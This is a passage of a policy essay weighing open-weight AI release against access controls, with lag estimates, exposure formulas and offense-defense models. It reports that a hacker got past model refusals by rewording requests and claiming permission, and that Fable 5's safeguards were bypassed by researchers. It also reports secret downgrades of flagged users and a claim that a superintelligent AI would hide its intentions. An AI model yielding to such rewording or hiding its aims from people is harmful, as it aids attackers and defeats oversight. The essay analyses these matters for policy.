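Narayanan and Kapoor find support in the history of computer security. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such transitions can be painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

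Amodei agrees with much of the open letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control over their own systems. He objects that the signatories assume that broad access helps defenders more than attackers and that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. The letter contains no measurements of either. A defender may be right to want a model even if everyone would be safer without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lets defenders stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but lets attackers mount four times as many. Giving it to both sides doubles the number of successful attacks. Once attackers have it, though, withholding it from defenders would double the number again.

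Defenders can also get a strong model without a public release. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could repair their systems. This gave those companies more than parity with attackers, who did not yet have an equivalent model.

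Vetted access reaches few defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor consider Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended too. Admitting them all would make the vetting harder. If each participant had a 0.2% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, fifty participants would give about a 10% chance a year of at least one such lapse, and 5,000 would make one almost certain. But such a lapse is less serious than a leak of the weights, because the developer can close the account. A school with no security staff would also gain little from permission to use Mythos or from a free 1.4-terabyte file, because it needs a supplier that finds and fixes the flaws in its software.

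Someone can accept the parity argument without wanting open release. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their comparison of AI with earlier technologies but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right anyway. It argues that because AI is so unusual, slowing defensive work while adversaries improve their attacks would be especially dangerous. But it also argues that the United States and its allies should keep control of the technology's direction. On that view, defenders must keep up with hostile powers, but they can do so without giving everyone the same model.

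### Single points of failure

If thousands of hospitals, banks and government offices use the same closed model, someone who finds a way to manipulate it can attack all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms (self-spreading programs) that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A provider can also withdraw its model or lose permission to offer it. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. Anthropic could not have withdrawn copies that customers had already downloaded.

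Safety policy can also have a single point of failure. If a country's whole defense against AI misuse is to keep dangerous models scarce, one theft or one cheaper training method could defeat it. The damage would be greater if the country had neglected its other defenses because it trusted the controls. This is a strong argument against relying on access control alone, but not against using it as one of several barriers. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want strict nonproliferation, also recommend combining several barriers.

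Having a variety of models and being able to switch between them reduces fragility. Open weights help with both when several good open models exist, and they let a hospital keep a spare model in case its usual service fails. But if most companies build on the same open model, they share its weaknesses, and its developer cannot repair all the copies. Five closed models from different companies might be safer in this respect than one open model that everyone downloads.

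The letter's signatories rely heavily on a comparison with open-source software, which they think transparency has made more secure than secrecy could. An outsider can read a program's code, find the faulty line and suggest a correction, and the project then publishes a new version. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model and find bad behavior, but nobody can fix it by reading through the weights and correcting the wrong number. Outsiders can retrain the model, but the old copies remain.

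The incentives to update also differ. A company that ignores a software update usually endangers itself and its customers, so it has a reason to install it. But a person who refuses a safer version of an AI model may be the person its new safeguards are meant to stop. Howard concedes that an open model can never give the same safety guarantees as an otherwise identical closed one, because its users can retrain it for any purpose.

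The comparison with software works better for research. Open weights benefit research by letting outsiders study how a model works internally, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that under nonproliferation only a few companies' employees could do this. But much of this research could use models without dangerous capabilities, and Amodei does not object to publishing those.

### Power over everyone else

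Howard's main objection to licensing is that people who have a model can do more with it than people who use it through a service. Customers of a closed service can do only what the company permits, while people inside the company can retrain the model, remove its restrictions and use it to build a better one. Howard argues that if AI progress stalls, strict licensing will have been an unnecessary nuisance. His argument is strongest if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the future that most worries supporters of control, because licensing will then have put that technology in the hands of a few companies and the board that grants the licenses.

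Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar fear about government. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he writes that even despots in the past could not watch everyone and needed officials and soldiers who might refuse orders. AI could take over the surveillance, and robot armies could do some of the fighting. OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar technology would let an elite that small, or even a five-person board, rule a country. Such a regime might last forever because its opponents would have nowhere to regroup.

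Events in 2026 gave smaller examples of this kind of leverage, though none came close to tyranny. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts the release of Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic told users when this happened, except when the system flagged them for suspected distillation. Researchers objected to the secret downgrades, and Anthropic apologized and made them visible two days after the release. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) reports that after the June order cut off foreign customers, the British government began to study how losing access to American models would affect the country. The Stimson Center warns that other countries may turn to Chinese models instead.

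Evidence about attackers and defenders cannot refute the power argument. Even if biology turned out to heavily favor attackers, so that publishing a certain model would let terrorists kill millions, the company or government that kept the model to itself would still have great power over everyone else. But the argument would then be a better case for having courts, legislatures and outside inspectors restrain whoever has the model, or for nobody building it, than for publishing it.

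Buterin's own proposals illustrate this. He calls his philosophy d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies such as air filtering, quickly made vaccines and more secure software, which protect people without putting a central authority in charge. He also ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by one group with a decade's head start. A majority chose delay in every poll, and in seven polls the margin was at least two to one. Respondents to such polls are not a cross-section of the public, but the result suggests that people can oppose a monopoly without supporting unrestricted access.

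In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) responds to critics who said powerful AI might arrive before defensive technologies were ready. He favors making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would support a worldwide ability to cut available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international institutions all signed an approval each week. Each approval would apply to all the chips at once, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips while keeping their own running.

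Buterin distrusts central power, yet this proposal of his would be a drastic chokepoint control. He finds it acceptable because it limits everyone equally. He thinks it would be much riskier for the United States to race ahead and then force limits on China. He also regards both measures as temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

Open weights are only a partial remedy for concentrated power. A village clinic and a large government can download the same large model, but the government can run thousands of copies at once, while the clinic probably cannot afford the hardware for one. In Kahn's account, Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing power is expensive. Buterin also doubts that many rival AIs would stay in balance without help. In Ethereum, the share of the most popular version of one key program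 fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only after deliberate efforts to reduce it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain regulation that only it could easily meet, and so eliminate competition from startups and open models. He thinks an AI agency would make models wait in long queues for approval while China went ahead without such limits, and he considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Howard raised a similar suspicion in 2023, pointing out that many of the people who wrote a prominent licensing proposal had connections to OpenAI and Google.

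Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn agreed with the general point and gave the example of San Francisco, which has strict food regulations and more than 3,000 restaurants. Big chains probably find compliance easier, but the public is still better off with the rules.

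These replies are good ones for small companies, but they don't cover Anthropic's most serious open-weight competitors. A laboratory that publishes the weights of a model nearly as good as Claude would not qualify for an exemption meant for weaker models. If the rules required developers to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic could comply, but the open laboratory could not, however much it spent. Such rules would favor closed companies even if everyone who wrote them were honest. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights, but whether they would depends on what a developer has to do when its model fails a test.

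A rule that benefits Anthropic might still be worth having. If a model could help novices make biological weapons, publishing it for the sake of competition would be strange. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the tests and judge the results.

### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put most of their effort into resilience, the capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks whatever tools the attacker has. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief when either asks for a persuasive email. Email filters, browsers that block fake websites and trained staff can stop the attack later, regardless of who or what wrote the message. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders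 for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Howard proposes similar protections for laboratories and other sensitive facilities, and argues that if AI can find a way to misuse them, it can also help people identify what needs protection. He admits that securing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but thinks it much smaller than restricting the world's computers.

The Stimson Center adds that restrictions compete with resilience for money and attention. Mythos could find software flaws faster than people could repair them, yet the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The contrast is suggestive, but it does not establish that restricting Mythos displaced spending on resilience. The administration might have proposed the same cut if it had left Mythos alone, and Anthropic paired its own restrictions with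 money and free use of its models for defensive work.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more convincing reason why restrictions might crowd out resilience. A president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order. Improving security for hospitals and schools is harder for the US government because it requires new laws, years of funding and cooperation among many agencies. Restrictions are therefore tempting even where they would achieve less. The same difficulty weakens their proposal, because a country that is bad at building resilience may still be exposed when dangerous models arrive.

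They acknowledge that promoting open models would help if AI remains a tool that people control, but might make an AI far more capable than humans harder to contain. They therefore recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. They also think that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare. The Stimson Center likewise accepts that holding back Mythos may have been the right choice at first, but expects an open model with the same abilities within a year.

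## The argument that control buys time, and how much it buys

A third group of writers expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, but still wants some control because it gives software companies, hospitals and health agencies time to prepare. Many people in the other two groups could accept this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that nonproliferation mainly gives governments time to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow that limits on the most advanced models might help in the short run. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts and how much preparation remains, so this position depends on numerical estimates more than the other two do.

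### Why a capability spreads after a delay

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the cost of training. It treats a model's performance as depending on how much money a developer spends on computing power, how many calculations the chips provide for that money, and how well the algorithms turn those calculations into performance. AI chips doubled their calculations per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the calculations needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, every nine months. Together, the two trends would halve the cost of training a model to that accuracy about every six and a half months. The actual cost fell at close to that rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months.

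Cheaper training has two effects. It lets a developer with little money match what was previously the best performance (the access effect), and it lets a developer with a lot of money go beyond it (the performance effect). In Pilz and colleagues' illustration, the biggest developer is the first to build a model with some capability X. A mid-sized company does so later, and an individual later still, by which time the biggest developer has moved well ahead of both. So each capability spreads, but the gap between the leader and the rest need not close. It may even grow, since the leaders also spend more each year and keep their best methods secret. The gap shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending can no longer produce a meaningful lead there.

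Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people. They want leading developers to report such capabilities to governments, and both to use the period to build defenses, if possible with models that attackers don't have yet. Publishing a model's weights ends the period immediately. In some cases the period may never begin, because a small laboratory might build a dangerous biological tool before any large developer could warn of it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3. A head start may also be of little use in biology, because defenders with a very capable protein predictor might still not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

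### What people can do in the interval

Most proposals for managing the risks of advanced AI try to change which models exist or who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls for more effort on adaptation, which it defines as reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The manufacturer can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train employees to spot such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files (defense). It can keep false documents on its servers to make stolen ones worth less (remedy). If hackers shut down a city's power, backup generators in hospitals and a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid would limit the deaths.

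Adaptation is often slow because somebody has to recognize the threat, choose a response, pay for it and check that it works. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the danger. They therefore recommend that developers release their strongest models in stages, starting with a few users, so that everyone else has longer to prepare.

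Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes rules about the frontier from rules about a fixed level of capability. A government can watch the frontier by following the few largest data centers as they grow. But to keep people from getting help with smallpox, it has to watch more and more people, because that level of help keeps getting cheaper. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

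Toner therefore rejects the indefinite nonproliferation that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but she values the existing lag of months or years before open models catch up. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, and thinks they would be more convincing if they said so.

A control can lengthen the buffer by postponing the day when a capability becomes freely available, and a good forecast can lengthen it by letting people start work sooner. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. A month of earlier warning gives people as much time to prepare as a month of delay, and it restricts nobody. But a forecast only helps if governments and companies believe it enough to spend money, and they may find a finished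 model more persuasive.

Toner is not confident that the strategy will work. Several threats could arrive at once, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports something close to this. Z.ai retrained GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 and more than doubled its score on a test of exploiting software flaws, though there the developer did the retraining. Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have often adapted to dangerous tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

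### How much exposure a delay removes

Let *A* be the months of preparation still to do on the day a capability would become freely available without a control, and let *D* be the months by which the control postpones that day. Without the control, society is exposed for *A* months. With it, if preparation goes on at the same pace, exposure falls to

max(0, *A* − *D*)

which means *A* − *D*, or zero if the delay is longer than the preparation.

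Suppose a control adds six months of preparation time. If preparation takes five months, perhaps because it is mostly software repair, exposure falls from five months to none, with a month to spare. If preparation takes 24 months, perhaps because it means building vaccine factories, exposure falls from 24 months to 18. These figures are illustrative.

The six months of safety in the second case still have value, but how much depends on the risk of disaster in each exposed month. At 1% per month, the control lowers the total risk by about five percentage points in both cases, from 4.9% to zero in the five-month case and from 21.4% to 16.5% in the 24-month case. At 10% per month, it lowers the risk from 41% to zero in the five-month case, but only from 92% to 85% in the 24-month case. When attacks are likely, a delay that covers only a small part of the exposed period doesn't help much.

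The formula assumes that people prepare during the delay. If nobody does, exposure starts later but still lasts *A* months. If the control also takes the best models away from defenders, they might work at half speed, and a six-month delay would then remove only three months of exposure.

*D* is also easy to overestimate, because it covers only the delay that the control itself causes. Suppose open-weight models reach a capability six months after closed ones. Their developers might have needed four of those months anyway, because they have fewer chips and less experienced engineers. If a restriction on chip sales caused the other two months, its *D* is two. It would cut the five months of exposure to three and the 24 months to 22. Defenders can use all six months, since they can start work when the closed model appears, but a government can credit its policy with only two of them. Nobody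 has measured how much of the actual lag between closed and open-weight models is due to controls.

The calculation is different for safeguards on a closed model. Without them, attackers could use the model on the day of its release, so perfect safeguards would delay attackers for as long as open models take to catch up. Actual safeguards can delay them far less. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten violations in total. Each time, he got his answer by rewording the request less aggressively and stressing that he had permission, so *D* was about zero for him.

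### How far behind the open models are

Testers usually measure the diffusion lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this in June with a general index of AI ability. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 points, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long an open model would take to reach that score. Defenders mostly need to know how long they have before today's best closed model has a free equivalent, and a lag measured this way can estimate that only if past progress is a good guide.

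AISI's July 2026 study of hacking skills uses the same method. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen were suitable for technical people without much security experience, and eight were for experts with over ten years of it. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

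AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. Overall, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

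The open models also cost less. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. This discount is much smaller than DeepSeek's. AISI calculated its costs from advertised prices and ran the open models through other suppliers, so real costs may differ.

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. It gives less weight to the simulated networks than to the short tasks because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders watching, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A model that stalls partway through a network may lack hacking skill or be unable to carry out a long plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leans toward a general weakness as the explanation in *Import AI 465*, where he suspects that open models can do well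 on short tests and still lack some of the broader ability of the leading closed ones.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking skills and to GPT-5.2 in overall ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, makes estimates from its own indexes. In May, it reported that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a newer estimate for hacking, based on GLM-5.3.

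| Tester | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | 32-step simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | overall ability | best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

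The open model CAISI tested was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general capability, while Epoch's figures suggest the opposite. This may be partly because they covered different models and dates, but a difference of two or three months between fields seems no larger than the difference between methods. The October figure is not enough to conclude that open models have started to fall behind again.

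A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was only two months older, at 57.2%. On three mathematics tests, by contrast, every model, including GLM-5.2, scored at least 95% because the questions had become too easy to separate them.

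The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together just before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. On average, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tries, while the leading models averaged 20 successes. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of those models.

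Yet K3 did complete the whole 32-step attack in one run out of ten. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, and K3, a downloadable model, did so about three months later. K3 was still far behind for someone who needs an attack to work reliably, but much closer for someone who can keep trying. If its true success rate is 10%, ten independent runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. However, one success in ten runs is weak evidence for that rate, and in a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

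The lag is longer for someone who wants to run a model privately on ordinary equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. A well-funded group that can rent a cluster may therefore get a capability several months before a lone hobbyist who doesn't want to leave records with a cloud company.

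AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Hacking ability has since jumped again. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, the two OpenAI models broke into a harder simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security and no planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at it. If open models again take four to seven months to catch up, defenders have until spring or early summer of 2027. Even if controls caused that entire lag, which is very unlikely, *D* would be four to seven months. That might be enough time for a five-month repair, but would leave most of a 24-month one unfinished.

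Testing takes up some of this time. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, three weeks after the model became publicly available for download. For K3, the institutes published their results four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, which left time for a warning but hardly any time to act on it.

### The suspension of June 2026

A US government order in June 2026 offers a small test of these ideas. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12, the government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United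 States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

GLM-5.2 appeared within days of the American order. Sources give different release dates because Z.ai offered the model to subscribers of its coding service on June 13 and published the weights on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Accounts that place the release one day after the order, such as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, use the earlier date. June 16 matters more for control, because until then Z.ai could still have withdrawn the model.

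The timing made the order look absurd, since Washington had restricted an American model just as a Chinese company was giving one away. Uren concluded that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. He may be right about the eventual outcome, but GLM-5.2 was not that kind of model. Its hacking skills matched those of a closed model from February, and at 1.5 terabytes it was too large to run on a desktop computer. Z.ai could hardly have trained such a large model in four days, so the release would have looked much the same without the order.

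The better evidence that the order was futile comes from Anthropic's own tests, in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. For the ability that prompted the order, *D* was zero, because models that stayed on sale already had it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

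The order did keep people from using whatever capabilities Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had that other models lacked, but for less than three weeks, and defenders lost access too. Some American organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, while foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer. If the aim was to give defenders a head start, taking away their best tool for two weeks worked against it.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most powerful models. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began work on a scale for judging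 how serious a bypass is, and such a scale might have prevented the order. One of the scale's four criteria is marginal risk, or how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so officials had not concluded from the episode that access controls were pointless. The episode is poor evidence for or against a control that governments plan in advance, aim at a capability only one model has, and design so that defenders keep their access.

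### Waiting for a first small disaster

If the available delay is short, it matters when governments start to act. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues for letting them wait. He predicts that open-weight AI will probably not be sustainable in the long run, but he would not spend effort on banning it now. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them, as it did after the September 11 attacks and COVID-19, so people who ask for restrictions beforehand fail and use up goodwill. He expects governments to impose restrictions without urging after the first small disaster. He therefore thinks safety advocates should demand early action only on dangers where the first warning would come too late.

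Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI would come without warning, because a clever enough machine would hide its intentions until it could win. He expects hacking to be noticed in time, since criminals would do some billions of dollars of damage and the government would step in long before the internet collapsed. He also thinks open weights deserve a chance, because they could let people own their AI instead of renting it on a company's terms, and because defenders might cope better than he expects.

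Bioterrorism is the hard case for Alexander's argument. He takes comfort from the fact that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents killed no one. The list also leaves out plotters whom the police caught before they released anything. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin, do not spread from person to person, so a bigger attack needs more material. He also expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He predicts that an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person would then kill two, and that the government would panic and ban everything.

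The median death toll is a weak guide to this kind of risk. If nine attacks kill nobody and the tenth kills a million people, the median is still zero. The record supports the narrower claim that most people who have tried such attacks were bad at it, but a capable model might supply the expertise they lacked.

Alexander himself raises the best objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine further doublings. If effectiveness doubled every three months, the interval would last 27 months, and an average of one AI-assisted attempt a year would give a 90% chance of at least one attempt in that time. If it doubled every month, the interval would be nine months and the chance 53%. But attempts may be much rarer. Righetti's AI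 scenario implies roughly one serious attempt in 20 years to start an epidemic with an engineered virus, which would give an 11% chance of a warning even in the longer interval. Alexander is mostly considering cruder attacks, which are more common.

He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will be enough to get people's attention. The first reply is plausible, since easier attacks may tempt more people, but it also means that a catastrophe becomes more likely along with the warning. The second depends on whether a government alarmed by thefts through hacking would also restrict models because of the risk from biological viruses. It might well if the same models were good at both, but a developer could also satisfy regulators by removing hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, without removing the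 model's knowledge of biology.

An attack would also have to be recognizable as AI-assisted. When someone plans a crime with a closed model, the developer may have a record of the conversation. With a downloaded model, the police would have to find the attacker's computer to get one. Even a clear warning would come after the model used had spread, so a ban could only stop later and stronger models. Waiting works if the models already in circulation when the first disaster happens are too weak to cause a much bigger one, and if the ban covers developers in both China and the United States.

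Hacking has since provided something like a first shock. In late October 2026, companies disclosed so many critical software flaws, including ones in GitLab, that people began to call it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to become real. Lambert reported that emergency teams were under strain as more people joined the effort to repair the internet's software, and he took this as a sign that the system was working. Disclosed flaws are not attacks, and closed models may have found many of them. The reaction so far looks more like adaptation than the panic Alexander predicted, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro a few weeks after the disclosures.

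## When spreading a capability helps attackers more than defenders

The three positions on control rest partly on different guesses about who gains when everyone gets the same tool. The signatories of Microsoft's open letter expect defenders to gain more. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more, and people who want more time worry that attackers will gain first, while defenders are still preparing. Scholars of war have long studied a similar question, the offense-defense balance, which is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it for land wars as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the ratio is three to one, which favors the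 defender.

### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change a lot when both sides double their spending. If a country builds only half a wall along its border, invaders can march around the end, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. Extra spending by both sides therefore tends to help the attacker when budgets are small, because the attacker can concentrate on the gaps, and the defender when budgets are large enough to close the last gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany went around them in 1940, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

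Better AI helps both attackers and defenders in the way a larger budget would. A tool that finds software flaws ten times as fast is roughly equivalent to hiring ten times as many testers.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce it: the attacker finds gaps at moderate budgets, the defender can cover every possible point of attack at high budgets, full coverage of a point stops an attack there, and an attack that fails at every point fails altogether. A warship that defends itself with missiles probably never reaches full coverage, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in each other's way. Suppose it fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, 90% of interceptors work, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten, so more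 weapons on both sides help only the attacker.

### Flaws found and fixes delivered

Garfinkel and Dafoe's software example concerns zero days, flaws that attackers have found but defenders have not. Both sides search the same software without knowing what the other has found. If defenders also find a flaw, they fix it, and attackers can no longer use it.

In practice, a fix protects only the people who install it, and a small addition to the model can allow for this. Let *V* be the number of flaws in the software, *x* the share that each side finds, and *r* the share of the defenders' fixes that reach users in time. Attackers find *V* × *x* flaws. Defenders have found a share *x* of those as well and have delivered fixes in time for *r* × *x* of them. The number of usable attacks is therefore

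*V* × *x* × (1 − *r* × *x*)

When *r* = 1, this is Garfinkel and Dafoe's model for two sides that make equal efforts. The next table assumes 100 flaws and uses invented values of *x* and *r* for illustration.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable attacks if every fix arrives in time (*r* = 1) | Usable attacks if half do (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

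If every fix arrives in time, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. If only half the fixes arrive in time, the number of usable attacks keeps rising however good the tools become. The turning point is at *x* = 1/(2*r*), where *x* is the share of flaws each side finds and *r* is the share of fixes that arrive in time. Both sides reach it before finding every flaw only if more than half the fixes arrive in time.

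Even past the turning point, defenders may be worse off than when they started. Suppose people deploy 80% of fixes in time. As both sides go from finding 10% of the flaws to finding all of them, usable attacks rise from about 9 to about 31 and then fall to 20, about twice the original number. From that starting point, people would have to deploy about 91% of fixes in time for even perfect tools to leave defenders safer.

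The same formula shows the effect of a head start. Suppose half the fixes arrive in time (*r* = 0.5), and defenders get a tool that finds 90% of flaws while attackers still find 10%. Usable attacks fall from 9.5 to 5.5. Once attackers get the tool too, usable attacks rise to 49.5, the same as if there had been no head start. If defenders used the head start to raise *r* to 0.9, the number would be about 17. There is some encouraging evidence on the first step, producing the fixes. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws and fixed them as quickly as before, though customers still have to install those fixes.

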